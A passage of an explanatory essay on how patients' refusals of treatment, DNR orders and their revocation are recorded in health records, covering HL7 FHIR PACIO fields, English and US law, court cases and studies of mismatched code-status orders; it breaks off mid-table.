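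A structured entry makes a refusal easy to find, because a program can look up the treatment by its code and show a warning. But the entry can hold only the information its designers created fields for. Without a field for exceptions, the person entering the refusal has to leave the exception out or put it in a comment that other software may not display.

Finally, a clinician may write an order. In an emergency, nurses and resuscitation teams act on the active order. The note, the scan and the structured entry are only evidence for the clinician who writes it. A hospital's order menu might offer only "full code", "DNR" and "do not intubate", with no way to add "except short-term after surgery", so the order can record less of what she said than the other three records do.

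### The PACIO guide

FHIR, a standard developed by the organisation HL7, defines how health records are structured and exchanged. It divides a record into "resources", which are standard types of entry with set fields. An implementation guide explains how to use these resources for a particular purpose. For advance directives in the United States, the official guide is HL7's *PACIO Advance Directive Interoperability Implementation Guide* (2024). PACIO, short for Post-Acute Care Interoperability, is a project to improve the exchange of records between hospitals and the places that care for patients afterwards, such as nursing homes.

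Version 1, from January 2024, covers only documents that people write for themselves, such as living wills and appointments of agents. Version 2, which HL7 has not formally published, adds portable medical orders written by clinicians, including POLST forms and out-of-hospital DNR orders. The 2025 ballot draft, HL7's *PACIO Advance Directive Information Implementation Guide*, lists version 1 as the official version. The working draft, HL7's *PACIO Advance Healthcare Directive Interoperability Implementation Guide*, uses components built as late as 28 October 2026 but is still labelled "Ballot" and has a notice that it is not an authorised publication. If a software company supports only the official version, that gives little assurance that its product can handle POLST forms.

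The version 2 draft spreads a patient's wishes across several resources:

| What the system stores | FHIR resource | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The document | Composition, packed in a Bundle | A living will with its sections, author and witnesses |
| Its index entry | DocumentReference | Type of document, dates, custodian, and the file or a link to it |
| A treatment preference | Observation, which a CarePlan can tie to a medical condition | No ventilator in a permanent coma |
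| The agent | RelatedPerson | The patient's son |
| The agent's appointment | Consent | Decisions the son may make, and decisions he may not |
| A portable order | ServiceRequest | Do not give dialysis |

A patient's own document can be very detailed. HL7's list of contents includes preferences on ventilation, resuscitation and antibiotics, as well as religious values and "likes & joys". The sample records in HL7's draft also tie preferences to circumstances, with separate care plans for permanent severe brain damage, terminal illness and coma.

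This link to circumstances matters because a refusal has to be applicable as well as valid. A woman who refuses a ventilator if she has permanent brain damage has not refused one for treatable pneumonia. If a program copies the preference without the care plan, it turns a conditional refusal into a general one.

None of this detail is guaranteed, because the HL7 guide also accepts scanned PDFs. Two hospitals could both follow it and exchange only a scanned form with an index entry.

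### Dates and authors

HL7's *ADI DocumentReference* (ADI stands for advance directive interoperability) compares the index entry to a card in a library catalogue. Each entry must show its own creation time and that of the attached file. The time the patient completed the document is optional, since it may be unknown for a scan.

Suppose the woman signed her refusal in 2019 and a clerk scanned it in March 2026. Both required dates would then be in 2026, and the signing date might be blank. A program that treats the document with the latest date as the current one would rank this refusal above a POLST form she signed in 2023. It should compare signing dates instead, and if one is missing, it should report that the order of the documents is unknown.

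The card can also show an expiry date, which either comes from the document itself or is "applied in the context of use". A hospital's software could therefore give a directive an end date that the patient never chose.

A program can just as easily misread who wrote an order. The sample portable order in HL7's draft has separate entries for the author, the person who typed in the data, the person who supplied the information, the person who attested to the order and the organisation that keeps it. In HL7's profile for individual orders, *ADI PMO ServiceRequest*, the "requester" is the clinician who entered the order in the local system. The author of the original form appears only in the index entry. A program that treats the requester as the author could refer an emergency doctor with questions about the patient's wishes to a clinician who has never met the patient.

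### What the guide leaves out

Both versions leave out instructions that apply only to the current hospital stay. HL7 defines these as decisions, made with the patient or her agent, about which treatments staff may use in an emergency during the current episode of care. An inpatient's code status fits this definition, so the guide does not yet standardise the entry that hospital staff are most likely to act on. The portable order profile does not cover code status either, because it forbids any link to a particular stay.

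One reason for separating the two is that an order for one stay should lapse when the stay ends. The woman's old "full code" entry shows the trouble that a leftover order can cause. But if she moves to another hospital the day after telling her doctors that she would now accept a ventilator, her old living will could arrive correctly formatted in FHIR, while the guide has no standard place for her new instruction. A program that relied on the guide alone would receive her old refusal but not her change of mind.

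HL7's introduction also defers mental health directives to a later version. In these directives, people state in advance how they want to be treated in a psychiatric crisis. The draft does include a page of guidance on them and a sample from Maryland that developers can start from. The guide is also not meant to cover treatment preferences for people who cannot make and document their own decisions. For example, the wishes a mother reports for an adult son who has never had capacity would need another place in the record.

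### Recording a refusal as consent

FHIR has a resource called Consent. In the release on which the PACIO guide is built, HL7's *Resource Consent* lists refusals of treatment and DNR instructions among the intended uses, but HL7 had modelled only privacy, meaning permission to share information. In the current draft, HL7 still describes only privacy as "fully modeled" and no longer lists advance care directives as a separate use. People do use Consent for treatment decisions, but they have no formal model to follow.

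Parts of HL7's Consent format suit a refusal well. An entry can hold a basic decision to permit or deny, narrower rules nested inside it, and a link to the signed document. It can also record whether and when someone checked the instruction with the patient or her family. HL7 illustrates this check with an instruction about whether to give artificial respiration. The nested rules are less suitable, because most of their fields concern who may see which data and for what purpose. A developer who wanted to add "except short-term after surgery" would have to adapt a field meant for something else, and another developer might well pick a different one.

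The PACIO guide uses Consent for the agent's appointment and puts refusals in portable orders under ServiceRequest. IHE, another body that writes health record specifications, made a different choice in IHE's *Mobile Antepartum Summary*, which covers records of pregnancy care. It stores the directive itself as a Consent entry, with "deny" or "permit" and a code. The same refusal of resuscitation could therefore reach a hospital in any of these forms:

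- a Consent entry from a maternity record
- a ServiceRequest from a nursing home
- an Observation from the patient's own care plan
- a PDF

A program that checks only one of these places will miss refusals stored in the others.

A structured statement may also be less complete than the signed document behind it. HL7 acknowledges this and provides a link to the source, but warns that applications should not generally assume they have permission to follow it. A hospital would need to arrange that permission beforehand, because staff won't have time to request it in an emergency.

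### Refusals of blood

Rosa Pindo Mulla's refusal of blood was on a consent form and in a doctor's note, but not in an order. Code status can't record such a refusal because it only covers resuscitation.

The PACIO draft offers a more visible place to record a refusal. Its 17 coded options for portable treatment orders include "Transfusion of blood product", dialysis and invasive mechanical ventilation. The clinician creates an order for the refused treatment and sets a field called doNotPerform to "true". HL7 gives an example for non-invasive ventilation, which delivers air through a mask.

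A refusal recorded this way looks like a request for the treatment, except that one field, doNotPerform, reverses its meaning. HL7 marks the field as one that changes how software must read the entry, so a well-built program will not ignore it. But if a badly built connection between two hospitals dropped the field, a refusal of blood would arrive looking like an order for a transfusion.

The code is also broad. Some Jehovah's Witnesses refuse red cells but accept albumin, a protein extracted from blood. Recording that such a patient refuses all blood products would overstate her refusal, much as the fax to the judge overstated Ms Pindo Mulla's.

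### What US rules ask systems to record

US regulators certify records software partly against a federal list of data elements, the United States Core Data for Interoperability (USCDI). An example in HL7's *US Core Implementation Guide* links the advance directive element to version 5 of the list. Each certification rule adopts a particular version, so certified software has to support the element only once regulators adopt a version that includes it.

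Even then, the element requires little information. The matching profile, HL7's *US Core Observation Advance Directive Information (ADI) Documentation Profile*, records whether the patient has a directive ("yes", "no" or "unknown") and where any documents are. A "yes" entry is valid even without a link to a document. The emergency doctor would learn that the woman has a directive, but would have to find and open the document to learn that she refuses a ventilator.

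### One refusal, encoded two ways

The simplest way to store "no mechanical ventilation, except short-term after surgery" is a single yes-or-no field, "Refuses ventilation". The person entering the patient's wishes must then either leave out the exception by choosing "yes" or leave out the refusal by choosing "no".

A structured entry could look like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Treatment | Invasive mechanical ventilation |
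| Decision | Refused |
| Condition | Applies when she lacks capacity |
| Exception | Short-term ventilation after surgery; no maximum length stated |
| Author | The patient |
| Date signed | 14 May 2019 |
| Source | Scanned advance directive, page 2, with a link |
| Verification status | A nurse checked the entry against the scan on 3 March 2026; nobody has confirmed it with the patient since she signed |

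The verification field covers two checks: whether the entry matches the paper, and whether the woman still holds the view written there. The nurse confirmed only the first. A simple "verified" tick would not show which check was done, and a doctor in a hurry would probably take it to mean both.

Here is what a program that drafts orders might do with each version:

| Situation | "Refuses ventilation: yes" | "Refuses ventilation: no" | Structured entry |
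|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, no recent surgery | Warns against the ventilator, in line with her refusal | Drafts an order for intubation, against her refusal | Shows the refusal and the scan, and asks the doctor to check whether it still stands |
| One night of ventilation after a hip operation | Warns against a ventilator she accepts | Drafts the order, in line with her wishes | Shows that the exception applies and drafts the order |
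| Still on the ventilator ten days after the operation | Repeats the warning it gave on the first night | Gives no warning | Warns that "short-term" has no stated limit and that someone must decide |
| Pneumonia three days after the operation | Warns against the ventilator | Drafts the order | Shows the refusal and the exception, and reports that it cannot tell which applies |

Whichever value the single field holds, it is wrong in at least one of the first two situations. The structured entry is right in both. In the last two, it shows the doctor a question that the record can't answer, because the patient never said how long "short-term" was or whether a later infection counted as "after surgery". Her doctor could have asked about both in 2019, and a form with an empty box for the maximum length might have prompted the doctor to do so.

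The PACIO draft can express some of this with its code for invasive mechanical ventilation and its doNotPerform field. HL7's *Trial Period Extension* can record, as free text or dates, a period in which a patient tries a treatment before deciding whether to continue. That is close to her exception but not the same, because she would accept the ventilator to get through an operation, not as a trial.

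The draft's own examples show that the field can easily contradict the text. HL7 attaches a one-week trial of assisted nutrition to an order with doNotPerform set to "true" in one example, and a one-week trial of assisted hydration to an order with the field set to "false" in the other. A program that read only the field would withhold the nutrition and give the fluids, although the text describes a one-week trial in both cases.

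More fields take longer to fill in, and busy staff will leave some of them blank. If a hospital can add only one thing to a yes/no field, it should probably be a compulsory link to the source document, with a mark on the entry whenever the document contains a condition or an exception. The program still couldn't apply the exception, but the mark would make it stop and show the doctor the document.

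### When the record shows no directive

"No directive found", "none exists" and "not yet searched" are different values, and a system should store them separately.

| Value | What it means | What the system should store with it |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet searched | Nobody has looked, or the search failed or has not finished | Which sources remain |
| No directive found | A completed search of named sources returned nothing | The sources and the time of the search |
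| None exists | The patient, or someone in a position to know, said that she has not made one | Who said so, and when |

The US Core profile handles the absence of an advance directive reasonably well. HL7's example records "No" as the answer to whether the patient has completed a directive, with a date and the name of the doctor who recorded it. This answer may still be wrong or become outdated. HL7 notes that a relative may supply the information, and the patient could sign a directive the next day.

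"Unknown" is less useful because it does not distinguish a thorough search that found nothing from no search at all. The answer field is also optional, so it may be blank.

An empty result can mean that a program lacked permission to look. In one type of query that HL7 describes for consent records, an unauthorised user receives the response "no information is found". A program that reported this to a doctor as "no directive" would be presenting a lack of access as the absence of a directive. It should report that it had no access and keep the source on the list of places still to search.

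The difference between "not yet searched" and "none exists" also matters legally. Nobody at La Paz hospital consulted the national register that held Ms Pindo Mulla's directive, so the accurate entry on her arrival would have been "not yet searched". If the entry also names the unsearched register, doctors can see where they could still make the reasonable efforts that the European Court requires, whereas "none exists" would give them a reason to stop looking.

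Software can record a wrong answer that nobody entered. If the "has an advance directive" field defaults to "no", the system will record every patient who has not been asked as having no directive.

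## Changing or withdrawing a decision

Suppose the woman with pneumonia signed her refusal of a ventilator in 2019 and changed her mind in 2023. A thorough search would still find the 2019 form but might find no record of the change. The law makes revocation easy so that nobody is bound by an old form, but not every revocation is recorded.

### Who can revoke a decision, and how

In English law only the patient can revoke her directive, so her son cannot do it. A clinician can cancel an order, normally after talking to the patient or her surrogate, but that does not revoke a directive she signed.

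A patient in England who has capacity can withdraw an advance refusal orally, even if the refusal had to be made in writing. Under a separate rule in the Mental Capacity Act, conduct "clearly inconsistent" with the refusal can also invalidate it.

American states differ on whether a person needs capacity to revoke an advance directive. Section 166.042 of the Texas Health and Safety Code lets people revoke a living will whatever their mental state. California's Probate Code requires capacity but allows any method that communicates an intent to revoke.

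| Can a patient revoke a treatment refusal... | England | Texas | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| in speech? | Yes | Yes, once someone tells the attending physician | Yes |
| by conduct? | Yes, if it is clearly inconsistent with the refusal | Yes, by destroying or defacing the document | Yes, if it communicates the intent |
| without capacity? | She cannot withdraw it, but her words and acts can still make it invalid | Yes | No |

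California has stricter rules for removing an agent. The patient must sign a revocation or personally tell the provider who supervises her care. If she tells a night nurse that she would now accept a ventilator and no longer wants her son to decide for her, she has probably revoked her refusal but not his appointment. Software that recorded her remark as revoking the whole directive would probably be wrong about her son's appointment.

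The Texas rule helps a patient who wants to live but can no longer pass a capacity test. It also means that a single sentence from a confused patient can cancel a refusal she had thought about for years.

### HE v A Hospital NHS Trust

While she was a Jehovah's Witness, a young woman known in court as AE signed a printed form that refused blood in absolute terms and purported to be irrevocable. She later needed a transfusion but could not decide for herself. In *HE v A Hospital NHS Trust* (2003), Mr Justice Munby had to rule urgently on whether the form still bound her doctors.

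He held that it did not. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *Advance Decisions* (2012), a paper by English barristers, he reasoned that AE had revoked the refusal by rejecting her faith and becoming a Muslim, which destroyed the assumption behind the refusal. Even if that was wrong, he said, there was considerable doubt about the refusal, and doubt had to be resolved in favour of preserving life.

Munby also ruled that a patient can revoke a written directive orally, and that any term making a directive irrevocable, or revocable only in writing, is void. He compared an irrevocable refusal of life-saving treatment to signing oneself into slavery.

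The decision seems right for AE, but it would be a risky model for software. A program might detect a change to the religion field in a patient's chart and mark her refusal of blood as revoked. The change could be a clerk's mistake, and people also refuse blood for other reasons. The form in a later English case listed both religious conviction and the medical hazards of transfusion as grounds, and the second would still apply if the patient lost her faith. A changed religion field is a good reason to ask the patient or her family, but the program should not change the refusal's status until someone has asked.

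### Where the latest-statement rule fails

The latest valid statement usually governs. A directive has authority because it expresses what the patient wants, and a newer statement is normally better evidence of that. A clinical AI can't apply this rule just by sorting statements by date, because a date does not show whether a statement is valid or whether it conflicts with an earlier one.

Mr Justice Poole's judgment in *Re PW (Jehovah's Witness)* (2021) shows how hard it can be to tell whether a patient has withdrawn a refusal. Mrs W was 80 and had Alzheimer's disease and a bleeding stomach tumour. In 2001 she had signed a witnessed refusal of blood, to stay in force unless she revoked it in writing. One afternoon a geriatrician asked whether she would accept a transfusion to save her life. She replied, "in that case I would have it, if it was clean blood", meaning blood free from disease.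 Half an hour later she said she would not have one. When told that she would die, she answered, "In that case, I'll die", and said that she had made her peace with Jehovah.

The geriatrician wrote in his notes that, on balance, she had capacity to refuse. After reflection, he told the court that she did not, and that her second set of answers had been formulaic while the first showed some thought. Poole agreed that she lacked capacity, preferred the earlier of her two statements and held that the 2001 refusal was no longer valid. A program that used the most recent statement would have reached the opposite result.

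Because a patient without capacity cannot withdraw a refusal, Poole relied on the separate rule about inconsistent conduct. He read the rule to cover words as well as acts, including what a patient says after losing capacity. He added that courts should not strain to find an inconsistency.

Arguably he did strain. Besides the three o'clock remark, he relied on two omissions. Mrs W had given her children power of attorney in 2020 without mentioning the refusal, and in 2021 she had asked staff to remove a mistaken DNR order without adding that she refused blood. But the power of attorney didn't let her children make decisions about life-sustaining treatment, a limit that someone who had already refused blood in writing might well want, and asking for CPR is compatible with refusing a transfusion. Still, her doctors feared a fatal bleed at any moment, and Poole had to decide by telephone, finishing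 at 3.25 in the morning.

The two cases also differ on the burden of proof. In *HE*, Munby put it on whoever relied on the directive, while Poole put it on the hospital that wanted to set a directive aside. Poole's approach is better for patients who have signed a form and had it witnessed.

The latest entry can mislead for more ordinary reasons. A clinician may have entered it without asking the patient, as with a default "full code". It may concern a different treatment, or apply only for an afternoon. Before comparing dates, a program should consider only the patient's own statements about the treatment in question. It should then alert a clinician to any doubt about whether she had capacity when she made them.

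### Two kinds of status

When somebody revokes a directive, the record has to show it. HL7's *Document Lifecycle* explains the two statuses that HL7's guide to exchanging advance directives uses for this. One applies to a particular version of a document, such as the form the woman signed in 2019. The other applies to the index entry and tracks the document as new versions replace old ones. Each version has its own identifier, and a shared identifier links them all.

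A version can be draft, final, amended, revoked, deprecated (kept only for history) or entered in error. The index entry can be current, superseded or entered in error. The two can differ for good reasons:

| What happened | Status of the version | Status in the index |
|---|---|---|
| She signed a new version in 2023 | The 2019 version stays final | 2019 superseded; 2023 current |
| She revoked her refusal and signed nothing new | Revoked | No matching value |
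| A clerk filed a new version that the wrong person had signed | The new version is entered in error | The new version is superseded, and the earlier one can become current again |
| The whole document belongs to another patient | Entered in error | Entered in error |

A superseded version keeps the status "final" because it was properly completed. A program that checked only the status would treat both the 2019 and 2023 forms as finished and could not choose between them. Software should not delete superseded versions, because the hospital may need to restore one if its replacement turns out to be a mistake.

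Staff should not follow a document marked "revoked" or "entered in error", but the two labels differ on whether it ever applied to the patient. A revoked refusal was binding until the patient revoked it, so a doctor who withheld a ventilator because of it in 2021 may have been right. If the document was never hers, the doctor acted on another patient's wishes. A clerk who marks a revoked directive "entered in error" therefore removes from the record the justification for everything staff did under it.

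The index is least suited to a document that is revoked but not replaced. No newer document has superseded it and it was not a mistake, so by elimination a developer would probably leave it as "current".

### How a revoked directive can look final

The guide uses release 4 of FHIR (R4), in which a document's main status can only be preliminary, final, amended or entered in error. HL7 borrowed one of the statuses added in release 5 to cover revoked documents. The R4 status field can't hold this value, so it goes in an extension, a field that a guide adds to the standard set. HL7 instructs developers to leave the completion value in the main status field.

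A revoked refusal could therefore arrive like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Document status | final |
| Index status | current |
| Revoke status (extension) | revoked |

Software that reads only the first two rows will treat the refusal as complete and in force. If it drafts orders, it will warn the doctor against using a ventilator, although the woman now wants one.

For FHIR, HL7's *Extensibility* distinguishes ordinary extensions from modifier extensions, which change the meaning of the data around them. Programs should ignore ordinary extensions they do not recognise. If they find a modifier they do not recognise in data they are processing, they must do something safer, such as rejecting the record, asking a person to check it or passing on a warning. Any extension that is unsafe to ignore must be a modifier.

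Revocation surely meets that test, yet HL7 lists the revoke status on the index entry as "Is Modifier: false". A general-purpose program could therefore follow FHIR's rules exactly and still present a revoked refusal as final. HL7 does mark the field "must support", so developers who build to the guide have to handle it, but this is little help when a summarising tool built for ordinary hospital notes reads the same data.

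Relabelling the extension might not be enough. The lifecycle page puts it on the status field, but FHIR does not allow modifiers on simple values such as a status code. HL7's definition attaches the extension to the whole document or index entry, where FHIR does allow modifiers. A program that checks only one of those places could miss a revocation recorded in the other. Developers also forget to check for modifiers. HL7's *Understanding FHIR Modifier Extensions*, written for people who convert health records into research data, describes them as among the most frequently overlooked parts of the standard.

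HL7 has tried to stop software from discarding unknown extensions. In HL7's *Remove recommendation to ignore unknown extensions*, a reviewer objected that most developers would take "ignore" to mean "do not store". Under the agreed wording, systems should preserve such extensions where possible. This makes the revocation more likely to reach the next hospital, but someone there still has to read it.

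Until HL7 changes the guide, software should take "final" to mean only that the author finished the document. It should check everywhere the guide allows a revocation to be recorded. If it cannot interpret what it finds, it should tell the doctor that it could not confirm whether the refusal is still in force.

### Copies that outlive a revocation

In a change request on an early draft, HL7 accepted that when a patient revokes a signed document, software should update the index and leave the document intact. This preserves the signature and the history, but a copy separated from the index doesn't show that the document was revoked. Texas, by contrast, requires the physician or a designee to write "VOID" on each page of the paper copy in the patient's record, though this leaves copies in other records unmarked.

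Suppose the woman tells a doctor that she would now accept a ventilator, and the doctor correctly records that she has withdrawn her refusal. The next day, her old refusal may still exist in several other places.

| Copy | Why it is out of date | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Another hospital's file | It received the form months ago | The sender notifies recipients, and the recipient checks the source before acting |
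| A printed form at her home | Nothing updates paper | Staff ask her or her family to destroy it |
| A stored summary | Software wrote it before Tuesday | A new summary each time, or a visible date and a link to the source |
| An AI agent's memory | The agent saved "refuses ventilation" as a fact | The agent rereads the source before every action |

HL7 supports "on-demand" documents, which software generates from the record when someone requests them. Unlike a PDF saved on Monday, a summary made this way on Wednesday could include Tuesday's revocation, provided the software reads the extension.

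An AI agent that keeps notes between tasks may hold another copy of a patient's decision that staff don't know about. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents whose stored information shapes their later behaviour. It finds that researchers concentrate more on accumulating and retrieving this information than on correcting it or giving it up. An agent can follow a months-old summary over newer evidence because its search ranks the summary higher, and information from a deleted record can survive in notes the agent derived from it.

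Removing the note may not be enough, because the agent may already have acted on it. It could have cancelled an intensive care bed, or sent a nursing home a care plan that excludes ventilation. Ding and colleagues call rollback, the ability to undo such effects, the rarest capability in the life cycle they studied. A hospital would need a log linking each action to the record that authorised it. When the woman revokes her refusal, staff could then use the log to find and correct the care plan, rather than relying on someone to remember that the agent sent it.

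Good records will not show every change of mind. In *Re AB (ADRT)* (2025), a case about a disputed English living will, Poole said that a clinician is unlikely to know from the document alone whether the person later withdrew it. He advised clinicians to ask family or friends where possible. The case also shows that people, as well as software, can cause delays. AB's friends had apparently witnessed his living will about a month before his brain injury, but nobody gave it to his doctors for nearly four months.

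### How often preferences change

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which only 70% of patients' preferences for end-of-life care were stable over time. If that held for a hospital's stored directives, about three in ten would contain a preference the patient no longer had. But the figure comes without a time period, and preferences are presumably more likely to change over ten years than over ten weeks. It also doesn't show whether patients came to want more treatment or less, so it cannot show whether old directives more often lead to too much treatment or too little.

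Even so, at 70% most old refusals would still be right, so the figure is a much better argument for asking patients again while they can answer than for disregarding their refusals. Asking again is especially worthwhile after a new diagnosis or a stay in intensive care. Software could prompt that conversation, but it should not give refusals an expiry date, because that would discard the refusals of people who had not changed their minds.

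Surgery changes a patient's circumstances temporarily and more predictably. General anaesthesia often involves a breathing tube, and an anaesthetist can often reverse a cardiac arrest caused by the drugs. A patient with a DNR order may therefore agree to suspend it during surgery and recovery. The order should come back into force afterwards, so she has not revoked it.

Hadler, Fatuzzo and colleagues found 444 cases at five hospitals of the University of Pennsylvania Health System in which an inpatient with a DNR order had a procedure that needed anaesthesia care (*Preoperative Code Status Discussion in Older Adults*, 2021). Staff documented a new discussion of code status in 126 of them, or 28%. Staff may have discussed it in other cases without recording it, but an AI program or a night nurse would have had no way to find out.

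Of the 126 documented discussions, 109 ended in a decision to suspend the DNR order. Staff changed the order in only 20 cases and just wrote a note in the other 106. So in at least 89 cases, a note recorded the suspension but the order in the system stayed unchanged. A program that relied on the active order would have advised against CPR during the operation, even though the patient had agreed to CPR.

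One of the five hospitals had introduced extra measures, such as a DNR form specific to the procedure. Staff there documented a discussion in 67% of cases, compared with 23% at the other four. Because only one hospital had these measures, the form may not be the reason for the difference, but it is easy to copy. The form should also say when the suspension ends. If staff cancel the order for surgery and nobody remembers to reinstate it, the patient could receive CPR on the ward a week later against her wishes.

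### A frightened patient who says "help me"

A woman in hospital agreed to a DNR order last week, while she had capacity. At night she becomes breathless and frightened and says "help me". Nobody is in the room, but a bedside system records and transcribes her words.

She needs help at once, and a DNR order is no reason to delay because it covers only CPR. The system should alert a nurse immediately, however it interprets her words.

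It is much less clear that she has revoked the order. "Help me" could be a plea for CPR if her heart stops, but breathless people also say it when they want the breathlessness to end. Two words this ambiguous don't seem to meet either California's test for revoking a directive or England's test of clear inconsistency. Texas would not require her to have capacity, but she would still have to express an intent to revoke. The voice might not be hers if there is another patient or a television in the room.

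The system should also not discard the patient's words because she is distressed or has dementia. In *Re AB*, Poole said it would be "troubling" to wholly disregard a patient who lacks capacity but says she does not want to be bound by an earlier decision. The system should give the nurse the patient's exact words, the time and the recording, and leave the order unchanged. It should not summarise her words as "patient requests full treatment", because that would record a guess about her meaning as a revocation. The nurse can then settle the matter by asking her plainly, "If your heart stops, do you want us to try to restart it?"

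If her heart stops before anyone can ask what she meant, staff should probably follow the order she agreed to a week ago, because "help me" alone is weak evidence against it. If she had said "Help me, don't let me die," staff would have reasonable grounds to start CPR while they find out more, because those words bear directly on whether she wants to be kept alive.

### A psychiatric directive that binds its author

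Some people with recurring mental illness write directives to stop themselves from changing their minds. These are often called Ulysses directives, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast. A man with bipolar disorder might write, while well, that during a manic episode he will insist he is fine and refuse medication, and that doctors should treat him anyway. During his next episode, he shouts that he revokes the directive.

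English law gives a patient little power to bind himself in advance. He can refuse treatment in advance but cannot require it, so a request for treatment counts only as evidence of his wishes, as 39 Essex Chambers explain. Under *HE*, any promise not to revoke a refusal would also be void. Doctors may still be able to treat him under separate mental health legislation. Washington State's statute on mental health directives lets a person choose, when signing, whether to keep the power to revoke the directive while incapacitated.

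Washington's approach seems better for this man. If staff treated his shouting as inconsistent with the directive, as Poole treated Mrs W's remark about clean blood, the directive would fail in the situation he wrote it for. He predicted his objection and explained why doctors should not follow it, whereas Mrs W's form did not anticipate dementia. He also has a good chance of recovering and can then rewrite the directive if he regrets it.

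A manic patient may still be able to understand and weigh a decision about medication, and if so, he can revoke the directive like anyone else. A doctor who mistakes his anger for incapacity would be forcing treatment he has lawfully refused. That is a good reason to have someone outside the treating team assess his capacity.

Software should store a patient's choice about revocation with the advance directive, because a general rule that any spoken objection cancels a directive would defeat that choice. When the patient objects, the software should record their words, request a capacity assessment and leave the directive's status unchanged until a clinician has examined the patient. If the patient has capacity, their refusal stands and staff should record the revocation immediately.

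## How do-not-resuscitate orders go wrong

The "full code" entry for the woman with pneumonia may not reflect anything she said, and another patient's DNR order could be just as unreliable. Mistakes can happen when a patient states a wish, a clinician turns it into an order, other staff copy the order, the patient moves between care settings, or someone has to find the order because the patient's heart has stopped. Most of the research is from before 2022 and covers one or a few hospitals, usually in the United States or Canada. It is better evidence of how these mistakes happen than of how common they are today.

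### Misunderstood wishes

Conversations about CPR are often very short. *‘It's not magic’* (2021) analysed recordings of 51 interviews in which geriatricians admitted patients to hospital. The doctors raised CPR in 43 of them and spent an average of 1 minute 45 seconds on it. Eleven patients said they wanted CPR and 20 said they did not. The other 12 were unsure or left their wishes unclear.

A vague question can produce an answer that sounds clear. *Policy nudges toward medicalizing death and their impact on planetary health* (2025) describes Ms M., who had progressive cancer. Hospital staff asked if she wanted "everything done", she said yes, and they recorded "full code". Hardly anyone would say no to that question, and a patient who says yes may be thinking of antibiotics and attentive doctors, not chest compressions.

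Patients can also misunderstand their own documents. In 2008 the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory reported a survey of 264 hospital patients, 82 of whom had living wills. Only 7% of those 82 had involved a doctor in writing them. Once someone had explained CPR, 37% of the 82 said they did not want it, although their living wills did not reflect this.

The most direct evidence on DNR orders comes from asking the patients who have them. In *TRIAD XII*, Mirarchi, Juhasz and colleagues (2019) interviewed 101 hospital patients with DNR orders in Erie, Pennsylvania, or their health care agents. In 44% of cases the order conflicted with what the patient wanted, and in 38% doctors then rescinded it. A quarter of those who answered had not known about the order. The order conflicted with the patient's wishes in 22 of the 25 cases where they hadn't known about it, compared with 18 of the 64 where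 they had.

Only about 30% of the patients asked for CPR, a smaller share than those whose orders doctors rescinded. Some of the others may have wanted treatment that a DNR order still allows and worried they would not get it. The sample was also small and came from one hospital. It included only people with DNR orders, so it missed anyone listed as "full code" who would have refused CPR.

Turnbull, Chessare and colleagues (2019), in *More than one in three proxies do not know...*, asked the proxies of 122 patients in a Maryland intensive care unit what the patient would prefer. Of the 35 proxies whose answers conflicted with the code status, 32 said the patient would want less life support. But 103 of the 122 patients were "full code", so most of the possible errors were orders for too much life support. Together, the two studies suggest that both kinds of order are often wrong, but we can't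 tell from them which is wrong more often.

### Living wills read as DNR orders

A living will usually applies only in circumstances it describes, such as terminal illness. The TRIAD studies (The Realistic Interpretation of Advance Directives), led by the emergency physician Ferdinando Mirarchi, tested whether clinicians know this. *A living will misinterpreted as a DNR order* (Katsetos and Mirarchi, 2011) describes a real case in which physicians made that mistake.

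*TRIAD II* (Mirarchi, Kalantzis and colleagues, 2009) surveyed 127 ambulance staff at a training symposium. After reading a living will, 90% said the patient's code status was DNR, and 92% defined DNR as comfort care or end-of-life care. A crew that makes both mistakes could treat a patient with a curable illness as though she were dying.

The researchers then described three emergencies and asked what the staff would do. When they added the words "full code" to the living will, the share who would intubate the patient in one case rose from 15% to 56%. In the other two cases, the share who would give an electric shock to the heart rose from 40% to 59% and from 36% to 65%. Even with those words, 35% to 44% of the staff would not have given the treatment.

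Doctors disagreed too. In *TRIAD VIII*, Mirarchi, Cooney and colleagues (2017) sent nine scenarios to 1,366 physicians, of whom 54% responded. Between 68% and 78% took a living will or POLST form, read on its own, to mean DNR. They reached a consensus on code status and treatment in only two scenarios. A group that also saw a video of the patient explaining their wishes reached a consensus in four.

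Doctors can agree on the wrong answer, so their agreement doesn't establish accuracy. A survey also leaves out relatives, colleagues and the patient, any of whom might correct a misreading at the bedside. Still, an ambulance crew may have little more than the document to go on.

### Orders that nobody wrote

Hospital staff attempt CPR unless there is an order not to. That default makes sense, but a patient who refused CPR in writing can still be "full code" because nobody acted on the document.

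Meisenberg, Zaidi and colleagues (2019), in *Discrepant Advanced Directives and Code Status Orders*, checked 121 charts on the cancer, geriatric and cardiac units of their Maryland hospital. Of the 36 patients with a directive or POLST form that clearly limited life-sustaining treatment, 14 had "full code" orders. No note suggested that a doctor had intended the difference. The patients might have changed their minds, but the charts had no record of it.

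*Code status among surgical patients at a rural teaching hospital* found a similar gap. About 24% of the patients had advance care planning documents in the record. The admission orders included questions about whether a portable medical order was on file, whether the clinician had discussed code status and whether anyone had completed a new form. For 91% of the patients with documents, all three answers were "no". The first "no" could be correct, because a living will is not a portable order, but the second means nobody had recorded asking these patients about CPR before surgery.

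A conversation about CPR may not lead to an order. In the recorded admission interviews, 43 patients discussed CPR and 31 of them stated a clear wish, but only 13 of the 43 had a code status afterwards.

*Assessment of Discordance Between Surrogate Care Goals and Medical Treatment* (2020) found that almost half of the seriously ill older patients studied had an order or treatment that conflicted with the goal their surrogate had chosen. Most often, the patient was "full code" but the surrogate wanted comfort care or an intermediate level of treatment. Ten patients received CPR although their surrogates had not chosen life-sustaining treatment as the goal.

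Recent studies suggest that the problem persists. In *Resuscitation discussion practices* (2025), a survey of European geriatricians, 59% said that staff did not routinely record resuscitation preferences at admission. *Evaluating Compliance With Advance Care Directives and Resuscitation Plan Documentation* (2026) found that few patients who had a cardiac arrest in a regional Australian hospital had a resuscitation plan, although many of these patients were old and had already deteriorated during their stay.

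### Copies that disagree

Staff at three teaching hospitals affiliated with the University of Toronto recorded code status in five places, none of which updated the others automatically. *Frequency and clinical relevance of inconsistent code status documentation* (2015) compared the five records for 187 patients on general medical wards in 2010 and 2011.

| Where staff recorded code status | Patients with an entry | Who relied on it in a cardiac arrest |
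|---|---|---|
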